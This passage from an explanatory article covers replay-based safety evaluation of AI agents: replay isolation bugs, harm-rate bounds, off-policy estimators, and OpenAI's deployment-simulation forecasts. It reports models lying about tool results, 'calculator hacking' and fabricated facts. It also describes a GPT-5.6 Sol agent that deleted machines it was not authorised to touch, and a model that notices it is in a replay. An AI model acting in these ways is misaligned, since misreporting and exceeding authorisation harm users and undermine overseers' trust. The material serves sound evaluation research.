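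Seyedkazemi Ardebili traced the problem to the tool calls. The code included a component for handling them during replay, but the software never started it, so the replayed agent sent its tool calls to the live environment. In a direct check, one replay received its stored model response and then tried to open a real connection to the machine named in the recording. This didn't require a new model, because the model responses came from storage.

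The fault was not visible in the replay's records, which listed the recorded tool calls as served from storage when the software had served none of them, an error that Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected. An evaluator who relied on those records would have believed that the replay was isolated from live tools. NovaFabric's design limits the possible damage by replacing a tool with a dry run if the tool's recorded risk class is above the permitted level.

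Other products send calls to live tools by design. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to the company's replay tool Kitaru, warns that under the default setting a replayed call to `refund_payment` refunds the card again. The guide also recommends replaying a run unchanged before testing a new model on it, to check that the run can be reproduced. Under the default setting, that check would itself issue another refund. A user can instead set Kitaru to return recorded responses and fail when a call has no match. ZenML considers such a failure useful because it shows that the new run departed from the recorded one.

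Chronicle leaves a smaller gap. Developers mark the calls that it should record, and any call they forget to mark runs live during replay.

For the storage agent, a live replay could be dangerous even if the new model copied the logged model exactly, because the backups have changed since the recording. If the company reuses snapshot names, the command that correctly deleted `orders-01`, `orders-02` and `orders-03` last month could now delete three current backups. It is probably safest to run the replay on a machine with no network route to the real storage system and no credentials for it. A call that the replay software fails to intercept would then return an error instead of deleting a backup.

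## How much of the new model's risk can the log settle by itself?

If the evaluator discards everything after the first deviation, some runs have no outcome. The evaluator can still calculate how much those runs could change the new model's harm rate, which gives a range for that rate. Zhao and colleagues do this in AGENT-RISK by sorting the recorded runs into three groups.

### Agree, stop or continue

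At each step, the evaluator gives the new model the recorded input and compares its action with the recorded one, until the first deviation. If the new model takes the recorded action at every step, the run *agrees*, and the log contains its outcome. If the new model ends the run at the first deviation, the run *stops*. For example, the storage agent might decline to delete anything and hand the task to a human. The log doesn't contain this ending, but the agent takes no further actions, so the evaluator can decide in advance how to count it. In every other case, such as the wildcard deletion, the run *continues* differently and its ending is unknown.

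Each run belongs to exactly one group. If $H$ is the probability that the new model causes harm in a run, then

$$H = P(\text{agree and harm}) + P(\text{stop and harm}) + P(\text{continue and harm})$$

The evaluator can read the first term from the log, and the second too once there is a rule for counting stops. The log gives only part of the third. If harm occurred before the first deviation, the new model would have caused it as well, because it chose the same actions up to that point. The other continuing runs make up the unresolved share, $m$. At best none of them causes harm, and at worst all of them do. With $q_0$ for the share of runs already known to be harmful,

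$$q_0 \le H \le q_0 + m$$

These worst-case bounds require no guess about what the new model does after it deviates. The comparison starts at step 1, so the bounds apply to the deployment question rather than the branch question, at least for tasks like those in the log.

### A log of 1,000 runs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded runs and sorts them as follows.

| Group | Runs | Known to be harmful | Could still be harmful |
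|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 700 | 14 | 0 |
| Stop | 100 | 2 (before the stop) | 0 |
| Continue | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 16 | 200 |

The new model's harm rate is between 1.6% and 21.6%. Allowing for sampling error widens this to roughly 1–24%. A larger log would reduce the sampling error, but even a million runs in the same proportions would leave a gap of 20 percentage points, because that gap comes from the share of runs left unresolved.

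Dividing the 14 harmful runs by the 700 that agree gives a harm rate of 2%, but only for runs where the two models behave identically. Those runs are not a random sample, so 2% is not a reliable estimate of the new model's overall harm rate. Two models probably agree most often when a task has one obvious next step. They are more likely to differ when the instructions are ambiguous or something has gone wrong, and harm seems more likely there too. If 40 of the 200 continuing runs turned out to be harmful, the overall rate would be 5.6%.

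The 14 runs are harmful under both models, so they also can't show which model is safer. Any difference in harm between the models has to come from the other 300 runs.

Whether the range is useful depends on how much harm the developer will tolerate. A developer who tolerates harm in up to 25% of runs could approve this model from the log alone, and one with a limit of 0.5% could reject it. A developer with a limit of 5% couldn't decide either way without more evidence.

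Zhao and colleagues had this problem with their two retry gates and a harm limit of 0.25. The log could only narrow harm to 0.244–0.345 under the lenient gate and 0.100–0.451 under the strict one. Both ranges include the limit, so the log was not enough to approve or reject either gate. Harm would be at the lower figures if the agent gave up after a refusal, and at the upper ones if it broke the rules whenever it had another step. The log contained no refusals, so it could not rule out either kind of agent.

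A real new model can leave far more unresolved than the invented one. If it reproduces no run in full, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, and most of the deviating runs continue, the lower bound is nearly 0% and the upper bound is nearly 100%.

### Three assumptions

Like the branch question, the calculation assumes that only the model changes. If the company also alters the delete tool, a run may end differently even if the new model chooses every recorded action.

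It also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the change. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a gate that ends the run at the first command it considers too risky. They ran the same 400 tasks with and without a notice about the gate in the agent's prompt. The gate ended 153 runs without the notice and 181 with it, so replaying the logs made without the notice underestimated the share of stopped runs by 7 percentage points. Harm occurred in 10 runs either way. The test shows that predictions from a log made with one prompt can be wrong for another, but it does not prove that the agent was reacting to the gate in particular, because some other addition to the prompt might have had the same effect. A new model that comes with a rewritten prompt raises the same problem, because the recorded inputs contain the old prompt.

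The third assumption is about how to score a stopped run. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task, include any harm that came before the stop and assume none afterwards. Assuming no later harm could be wrong for the storage agent, because if it declines to delete anything, the disk may fill up and the database may stop accepting orders. The developer should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily pick whichever one leads to approval.

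Zhao and colleagues calculated how much their rule for harm matters, though they did not test the rule. In one log of 1,000 runs, a gate would have stopped 372 before any harm occurred, and the harm rate estimated by replay was 3.9%. If more than 16% of the stopped runs later led to harm, the overall rate would exceed 10%.

### What the log has to record

The most important detail is whether harm came before or after the deviation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a four-step run whose commands receive risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends the run at any score above 0.94 would act at the third step, so it would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that the run was harmful, the evaluator cannot tell which case occurred.

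In a test on 300 recorded runs, Zhao and colleagues calculated the certified harm ceiling for such a gate, meaning the highest harm rate they could not rule out from the log with 95% confidence. The ceiling was 0.064 when the log recorded harm at each step and 0.159 when it didn't, because the evaluator then had to count 37 runs as possibly harmful instead of 12. With a larger log of 1,000 runs, the ceilings fell to 0.051 and 0.111, but the one without step-level harm records was still more than twice as high.

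Those ceilings are for a gate that ends runs, so no continuing runs widened the range. Knowing whether harm came before or after the stop may matter less for a new model. Suppose that 12 of the 100 stopped runs in the invented log were harmful as recorded, two before the stop and ten after. Without the timing, the developer would have to widen the range from 1.6–21.6% to 1.4–22.6%. The 200 continuing runs cause most of the uncertainty in both cases.

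Zhao and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a log is sufficient for the agreeing and stopped runs if any two runs with identical records would contribute equally to the result. If two such runs would contribute differently, recording more runs in the same format does not help. Which fields matter depends on the change.

| Field | What the evaluator uses it for | When the log can omit it |
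|---|---|---|
| Exact model input, random seed and serving settings | Rerunning the model to find the first deviation | When the change affects only a rule that reads other recorded fields |
| Risk scores | Finding where a gate would act | When the monitor gives the same scores if rerun |
| Harm at each step | Separating harm before the deviation from harm after it | When the recorded calls and a fixed checker are enough to reconstruct it |
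| Cost at each step | Counting the cost of a run up to a stop | When another field determines it |

A developer can sometimes recover a field missing from the log. In an airline customer-service test, a violation meant changing a booking against the airline's rules. Because the recorded tool calls determined the state of the database, Zhao and colleagues were able to recover the timing of harm in all 1,200 runs by rerunning their checker on those calls.

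The first row of the table matters most for a new model, because the evaluator needs the exact input to find the first deviation, and a chat log may not preserve that input.

### How longer runs widen the range

The harm bounds widen as runs get longer and agreement falls. In Zhao and colleagues' 40-step test of a retry gate, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and the bounds went from 0.018–0.030 after one step to 0.043–0.473 after 40. The gap between the bounds at 40 steps, 0.43, is the share of runs that no longer agreed.

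The one-step range is narrow even though the gate would already have refused a command in 23% of the runs. This is probably because the agent cannot act after a refusal when the run ends after one step.

Length matters much less if the changed system stops when it deviates. On the same log, the harm estimate for a gate that ends runs stayed at 0.043 from 15 steps onward. All of these figures leave out sampling error. In addition, 17 of the 600 runs had unknown outcomes after a disk fault, and counting all of them as harmful would raise the estimate from 0.043 to 0.067.

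### Reweighting the recorded runs

Worst-case bounds ignore how similar situations turned out in other recorded runs. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which this information is enough to determine the new agent's harm rate. The logged agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two commands, one that causes harm 25% of the time and one that causes it 75% of the time. The new agent always picks the command that the logged agent did not. The two never agree, so the worst-case bounds run from 0% to 100%. But the log has many runs with each command, and the new agent would also use each command half the time, so its harm rate is 50%.

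Estimating how one agent would perform from data collected by another is called off-policy evaluation, where a policy is whatever chooses the actions. A basic method is importance weighting, whose origin *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. Each recorded run counts for more if the new model was more likely than the logged model to produce its actions, and for less if it was less likely. For a run of $n$ steps, the weight is

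$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the logged model. The estimated harm rate is the average of $w_i Y_i$ over all recorded runs $i$, where $Y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ was harmful and 0 if it was not. The formula doesn't include the environment's own probabilities. As Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, note, these are the same for both models and cancel out.

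Suppose the logged storage agent deleted snapshots by name in 900 of 1,000 runs and by wildcard in 100. None of the named deletions caused harm, but 50 of the wildcard deletions did, because the locks that protect recent snapshots were off half the time. The new model would use the wildcard in 40% of runs instead of 10%, so each wildcard run has a weight of 4. The estimated rate of harm is 50 × 4 / 1,000, or 20%. This is correct because half of the new model's wildcard runs would cause harm, and half of 40% is 20%.

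Doubly robust estimation adds a second source of information, a statistical model $\hat q$ that predicts how likely each action is to cause harm. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat q(h_i, \pi_{\text{new}}) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat q(h_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the predicted harm if the new model chose the action. The second part corrects that prediction using its errors on the recorded actions, with the same weights as before. If the statistical model wrongly gives the wildcard a 30% chance of harm, the first part comes to 12%. This prediction is 20 percentage points too low for the recorded wildcards, so the correction adds 8 percentage points after weighting and brings the total back to 20%. The method is called "doubly" robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the action probabilities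 are correct.

Both methods need overlap, meaning that the logged model must have had some chance of taking any action the new model might take. Suppose the logged model had never used the wildcard. All 1,000 runs would then contain harmless named deletions, and importance weighting would estimate the new model's harm rate at 0%. The weights would average 0.6 instead of 1, which is one sign of trouble, but a common variant rescales them to average 1 and would hide that sign. The doubly robust estimate would be 12%, and nothing in the log could correct it.

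### Why agent runs have so little overlap

Gonuguntla says these methods are hard to use on agents because the runs are long and the actions are free text.

Long runs are a problem because each run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at every step. If the logged model picks each half the time and the new model picks one of them 80% of the time, the ratio at each step is 1.6 or 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, the number of recorded runs divided by the average squared weight is the number of the new model's own runs that would be equally informative.

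| Steps | What 1,000 recorded runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 215 runs of the new model |
| 15 | About 10 |
| 50 | About 0.0002 |

For two models that disagree only moderately and have only two actions to choose from, a developer would need nearly 5 million recorded runs of 50 steps to learn as much as from running the new model once.

Free text makes the problem worse. A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences at each token can leave almost no overlap, as *OTROPE* (2026) points out. A habit of writing `ls -la` instead of `ls -l` could push a run's weight close to zero. An evaluator could group commands that have the same effect, but would then need the total probability of every way of writing each one. Developers who use a model through a company's interface often can't get these probabilities.

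Runs logged from a model at temperature 0 are even harder to reweight, because the model in principle takes only one action in any given situation. The log therefore contains no information about the alternatives.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on agents that answered questions, shopped on a simulated website and carried out tasks in text-based worlds. They made agents of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of a model's actions with random ones. They ran these agents in the actual test environments and compared the results with each estimator's ranking. They calculated that, with half the actions random, the weights for different runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

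A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the real results. Importance weighting averaged −0.61 over six comparisons, so it tended to rank the worse agents higher. Doubly robust estimation averaged −0.15. The variant that rescales the weights averaged +0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute its apparent successes to ties that arose when numbers became too small for the computer to store.

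These results are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues compared the estimators with their own method, and five of the six comparisons involved only five agents each. However, they gave the estimators the logged model's token probabilities, which a developer may not have. The exact correlations probably mean little, but the estimators' failure is what the calculation for long runs predicts.

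### Few actions and a randomised log

Reweighting has worked much better when each decision is independent of the others and the logged system chose at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used such a log to test methods for choosing the main story on Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, Yahoo picked the story at random from about 20 articles and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it.

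To test a new method, the evaluator goes through the log one visit at a time, keeping a visit if the new method would have shown the same article and discarding it otherwise. The click rate among the remaining visits is the estimate.

This procedure resembles the calculation that gave 14/700, since both use only the cases where the new system agrees with the log. The procedure works for the news articles because each visitor's article was chosen at random. With $K$ articles, every visit has the same $1/K$ chance of a match, whoever the visitor is and whether or not they would click, so the visits that remain are a fair sample. But in an agent log, whether the models agree depends on the situation, which also affects the risk of harm.

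Li and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the visits are independent of one another. They also checked it against live traffic, using a log of about 40 million visits. The estimated click rates closely matched the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day's total.

The evaluator discards most of the log. With 20 articles, only about 2 million of the 40 million visits would remain. That is still enough data for the news method because each visit is a separate decision. But an agent that chose among 20 actions at each of five steps would match a random log in only one run in 3.2 million.

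Suppose an agent's only task is to read each refund request and approve it, reject it or refer it to a person. If the logged system made some of these choices at random with known probabilities, an evaluator could estimate from the log how a new model would do. With three equally likely options, the new model's choice would match the logged one about a third of the time. Importance weighting also works with unequal probabilities, as long as none is close to zero.

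To evaluate single answers, a developer may not need reweighting, because the new model can generate new answers to grade. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that generating text is cheap and grading it is the main expense. For an agent, the developer also needs the environment's response, which the model can't supply by generating more text.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that full randomisation may be unacceptable in applications where the risks are high. This limit is most severe for safety, because the actions a developer most needs to know about are the ones nobody would let an agent take at random. A company could have its storage agent ask for confirmation before a random half of its deletions and learn from the log what would happen if the agent always asked, but it would not have the agent delete all its backups in a random sample of runs to find out how much damage the wildcard does.

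## What can be concluded if the replay stops at the new model's next response?

Truncated replay stops after the new model's next action or turn. It can show whether the model would propose a dangerous command without anyone having to execute the command. OpenAI, which calls this method deployment simulation, has used it to forecast how often its models would misbehave after release and has compared those forecasts with the models' actual behavior.

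### One regenerated turn

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from recent conversations between users and the model now in service. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one in its conversation. The new model then writes the next assistant turn. An automated audit searches these turns for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already listed, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) decides whether the turn contains it. The share of turns the grader flags is the forecast for that kind. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders read a sample of its real conversations.

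Write $X$ for the new model, $Y$ for the logged model, $D_Y$ for the mix of prefixes in the logged model's conversations and $c$ for a kind of misbehaviour. The forecast is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = P(\text{grader flags } c \mid h \sim D_Y,\ \text{next turn by } X)$$

The deployed rate, $r_c(X)$, is the share of the new model's turns that the grader flags once people are using it. In deployment, the prefixes come from the new model's own conversations, and the turns come from the production system instead of a test setup. The method estimates this rate with $r_c(X \to Y)$, which answers the branch question for a single turn, averaged over many prefixes.

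Both rates depend on the grader, whose mistakes matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, a grader that wrongly flags 0.01% of the other turns will double the measured rate. The forecast could still look accurate, because the same grader would make the same mistakes after release.

### How good were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the others involve deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

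The 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error is the same size for rare and common behaviour. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates without any simulation gives about 0.87.

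Four of the 20 kinds show how much the accuracy varied. The figures are rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools roughly tripled, as the simulation had predicted. For fabricated facts, a developer would have done better to assume no change.

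Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat that assumption overall, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but not on average. The score measured how surprising the observed counts would be under each prediction, so large misses on common behaviours counted heavily. With fabricated facts and calculator hacking excluded, the simulation would have had the better average score.

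The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. A developer probably cares most about large changes, but can't tell before release which rates will change. Across all three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes, and it did better than OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts on the kinds that both cover.

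### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found that their audit would have caught the behaviour beforehand. This is the best evidence that the method can find a new kind of misbehaviour, but it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

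For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated the same behaviour by a factor of 21. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but its rate tripled. A developer using this method can therefore discover a behaviour in one model and nearly miss it in a later one.

### Three versions of the test

The p-value of 0.66 comes from the last of three versions of the analysis. The other registered test compared the forecasts with estimates based on the difficult prompts.

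| Version | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but none of them looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then discovered that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a much worse guide than they were. They also found a programming error that had weakened the estimates from the difficult prompts, so both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison.

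These corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues say that the final result against the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory. No version supports the claim that simulation beats the previous model's rates overall. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release decision. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, and they were registered before anyone saw the outcomes, but the forecasts in the table of four behaviours date from April.

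### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's conversations differ from the old model's, or because the test environment differs from the production system. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by having it regenerate turns in its own conversations. With $X$ for GPT-5.4 and $Y$ for GPT-5.2,

$$\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X \to X)}}_{\text{prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

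The two errors can cancel. If the old prefixes doubled the measured rate and the test environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

The test environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test software sampled from the model differently than the production system did, and say they have since fixed this.

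The developer can't calculate $r_c(X \to X)$ before release, because the new model has no conversations yet. They can run the same check on the old model by having it regenerate turns in its own conversations and comparing the resulting rate with its rate in production. This serves much the same purpose as a control branch. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a gap between these two rates for GPT-5.4 and concluded that its estimates likely had "meaningful bias". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports smaller errors for GPT-5.5, with a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

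The GPT-5.6 forecasts also compare one simulation with another. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and GPT-5.5 both respond to the same GPT-5.5 prefixes, so a fault that changes both rates by the same factor cancels out of the comparison. But if the test environment prevents a behaviour altogether, both models will score zero. OpenAI observed no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol simulation, which is reassuring only if a model prone to calculator hacking could still do it in the repaired environment.

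A forecast is also hard to check if the measuring method changes before the results are collected. OpenAI says it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's later behaviour because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to the release of their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last assistant turn in about 100,000 of these conversations.

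In Williams and colleagues' analysis, forecasts from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, slightly worse than the 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. In the WildChat replays, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in actual use, although the behaviour was new with that model. Replay can therefore reveal a new model's unwanted behaviour even when the old conversations contain no examples of it.

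For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, so they contain little that resembles a long agent run.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had also been tested with Petri, a tool that looks for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and their ranking there was almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks or because both rankings mostly reflect everyday failures, such as badly judged refusals.

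### How rare can a behaviour be?

If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of turns, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent regenerated turns is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a developer replays 100,000 turns, a behaviour needs a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the grader catches every case and finds none in $N$ turns, the developer can rule out only rates above roughly $3/N$ with 95% confidence. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

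A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. It would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. A developer might accept 100 false claims about a web search, but would be much less likely to accept 100 companies losing all their backups.

Discovering an unknown behaviour takes more cases than counting a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of its real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times. If so, it would almost certainly detect any with a rate above about 0.003%, because a behaviour at that rate would be expected to occur about 20 times in the sample. The assumption is weak because they have shown that the audit works on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking.

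Some methods learn more from each sample by concentrating on responses where problems are more likely. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that reliably measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples. Its method devotes more samples to partly written responses that look informative. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a harmful output is for a given input. Anthropic has tried extrapolating from behaviour it can observe to behaviour too rare to appear in testing.

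These methods address the randomness in a model's output. For an agent, the situation itself may be what is rare, such as a storage system whose locks are off on the day the disk fills up. Sampling one prefix more efficiently doesn't help if the log contains no prefix from such a situation. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about new abilities, since even a corrected sample of old conversations will miss a risk that those conversations never bring out.

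### A turn can contain a whole run

In a chat, a turn is usually one message. An agent's turn is everything it does between one user message and the next, which Williams and colleagues say can involve hundreds of tool calls. The storage agent takes all five steps after a single instruction, so its entire run is one turn. If an evaluator asks the new model for its next turn, the model writes `delete orders-*` and then needs a response from the storage system before it can continue.

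The evaluator can avoid this by stopping at the first tool call and scoring only the proposed call. But the test then misses any harmful call that would follow a cautious-looking one. If the new model would list the backups again before deleting them all, the evaluator records only the listing. If the turn continues, something has to supply the results of the tool calls. OpenAI has another language model write them for its coding agents.

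Even the chat forecasts didn't completely avoid the problem, because ChatGPT can call tools within a turn. Calculator hacking, for example, is a way of using the browser. But the forecasts excluded conversations with attached files, as well as traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and from the interface that other companies build on, so the 0.91 correlation provides little evidence about agents that edit files or manage databases.

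### Attempts and outcomes

Truncated replay can be used to estimate how often the new model attempts an unsafe action. Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 recorded prefixes, from separate runs, that end just before a deletion, and the new model proposes deleting a protected snapshot in 40 of them. The evaluator can conclude that the model attempts this in roughly 0.3–0.5% of such situations. A developer who considers any such attempt unacceptable could reject the model on this evidence.

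But, as with the wildcard, the result doesn't show how often the company would lose a backup. The score is also the same whether a model repairs its mistakes or hides them.

The replay can also miss harm that takes several actions. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a case from OpenAI's internal use in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working directories. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. A replay that stopped after the failed search would have recorded nothing wrong, and one that stopped when the model chose other machines would have recorded an attempt but not the damage or the later admission.

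The evaluator also can't turn a rate per action into a rate per run without further assumptions. An agent that attempts something harmful in 0.1% of its actions would do so in 18% of 200-action runs if the attempts were independent, but in only 1% if they came in bursts of 20. Truncated replay returns the model to a recorded prefix each time, so it can't show whether one harmful action makes another more likely.

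### Would simulating several turns help?

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments. They give no figures, but the result is plausible for chat. The sampled prefixes include conversations already well under way, and a grader can recognise most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in a single response. Simulating more turns also requires a simulated user, which may behave differently from a real one.

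This finding probably does not carry over to long agent runs, where early actions shape later ones and the harm may not be visible until the end. Even for chat, OpenAI runs separate tests on subjects such as mental health, because some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. In these tests, a simulated user reacts to the model and a grader checks every response. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the tests don't contradict the finding about average rates.

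There is some evidence that single turns can be informative about agents. OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model in internal use. But some of the prefixes came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and each simulated turn could contain many tool calls. The agreement doesn't show that one action is enough, or that the simulation would predict the final state of a long run. A direct test would compare single-turn forecasts with the harm observed when the new model runs to the end, which requires a way to return results for its tool calls.

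## What can be concluded if the missing responses are filled in?

Partial replay lets the new model keep working after its first deviation. When the model makes a call that has no recorded response in the log, the evaluator has to return a substitute response or stop the run, and that choice can change how safe the model looks.

### Six ways to answer the wildcard

Suppose again that the new model writes `delete orders-*` at step 3. The real storage system has no locks, so the command would have deleted all seven snapshots, but the evaluator cannot learn this from the log.

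| Rule for an unmatched call | What the new model receives | Effect on the safety measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | "Command failed" | Shows no damage, but may provoke other misbehaviour |
| Return an empty result | Nothing | Depends on how the model interprets silence |
| Adapt the nearest recorded response | "3 snapshots deleted" | Hides the damage |
| Have a language model write a response | "7 snapshots deleted", or "4 snapshots are locked" | Depends on the language model's guess |
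| Query a read-only live service | Today's backups, all still there | Hides the damage |
| Halt | Nothing, because the run ends | Records the attempt and leaves the outcome unresolved |

An empty result can mislead the model, even though it may look like the most cautious choice. Many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed, so the new model may treat its deletion as successful. If the model first checks which applications still use a snapshot, an empty result means that none do. The model may then delete a snapshot it would otherwise have kept, and the evaluator would blame it for a mistake that the replay caused.

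Using the nearest recorded response works better for some tools than for others. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests travel-planning agents with more than 250,000 stored tool records and retrieves related records when it finds no exact match. The price of a similar hotel is often a reasonable estimate, but two deletion commands that differ by a few characters can have completely different effects.

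A read-only live service can't carry out the deletion, so it can only answer the model's later queries. If the model lists the backups at step 4, it receives the company's current list instead of the one from the day of the recording. Read-only access can also cause harm, because a web request can carry confidential data in its URL.

An evaluator who halts a run at a missing response doesn't have to invent one, but must count the run as unresolved. If the new model departs from most recorded runs early, the evaluator learns little more than from truncated replay.

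### Why an error message isn't neutral

Williams and colleagues write that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment", and give this as a reason to reproduce the failures that occurred in the original run. They don't say how often failures have this effect. Even so, an evaluator who replaces every missing response with an error may cause some of the misbehaviour that the test counts.

Some researchers use such errors deliberately to test agents. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes scenarios with working tools and replaces successful responses with failed logins, missing resources or messages that a service is unavailable. Another variant returns only part of the data. These are two of five "adversarial" changes meant to expose weaknesses in agents. An evaluator who returns errors for unmatched calls adds a similar stress test at the steps where the new model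 differs from the old one.

This can make a comparison between models unfair. Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of runs when their tools work and in 6% of runs when a tool fails. The logged model, rerun as a control, makes an unmatched call in 10% of runs, and the new model does so in 70%. The measured rates of misbehavior would be 2.4% for the logged model and 4.8% for the new one. The new model would look twice as dangerous only because it receives more errors.

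The bias can also make the new model look safer than it is. After receiving "command failed", the model might delete the three expired snapshots by name and finish the task correctly. The real system would have carried out the first command, so the model would have had no chance to correct it.

The wording of an error message can also affect what the model does next. "Service unavailable" may lead the model to try again, while "permission denied" may lead it to look for other credentials. A message such as "no recorded response for this call" reveals to the model that it is in a replay.

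### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to replay the work of Codex, the company's coding agent, before letting employees use a new model. Many of Codex's tool calls depend on outside systems that are often impractical to rebuild, so the researchers had another language model supply the responses.

The study used about 120,000 runs from employees' work, sampled from those with the full state of the code available. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 continued from their prefixes. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, with four aids.

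- It could read the original run. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4, the simulator could return the same result, and for a similar call it could adapt the recorded one.
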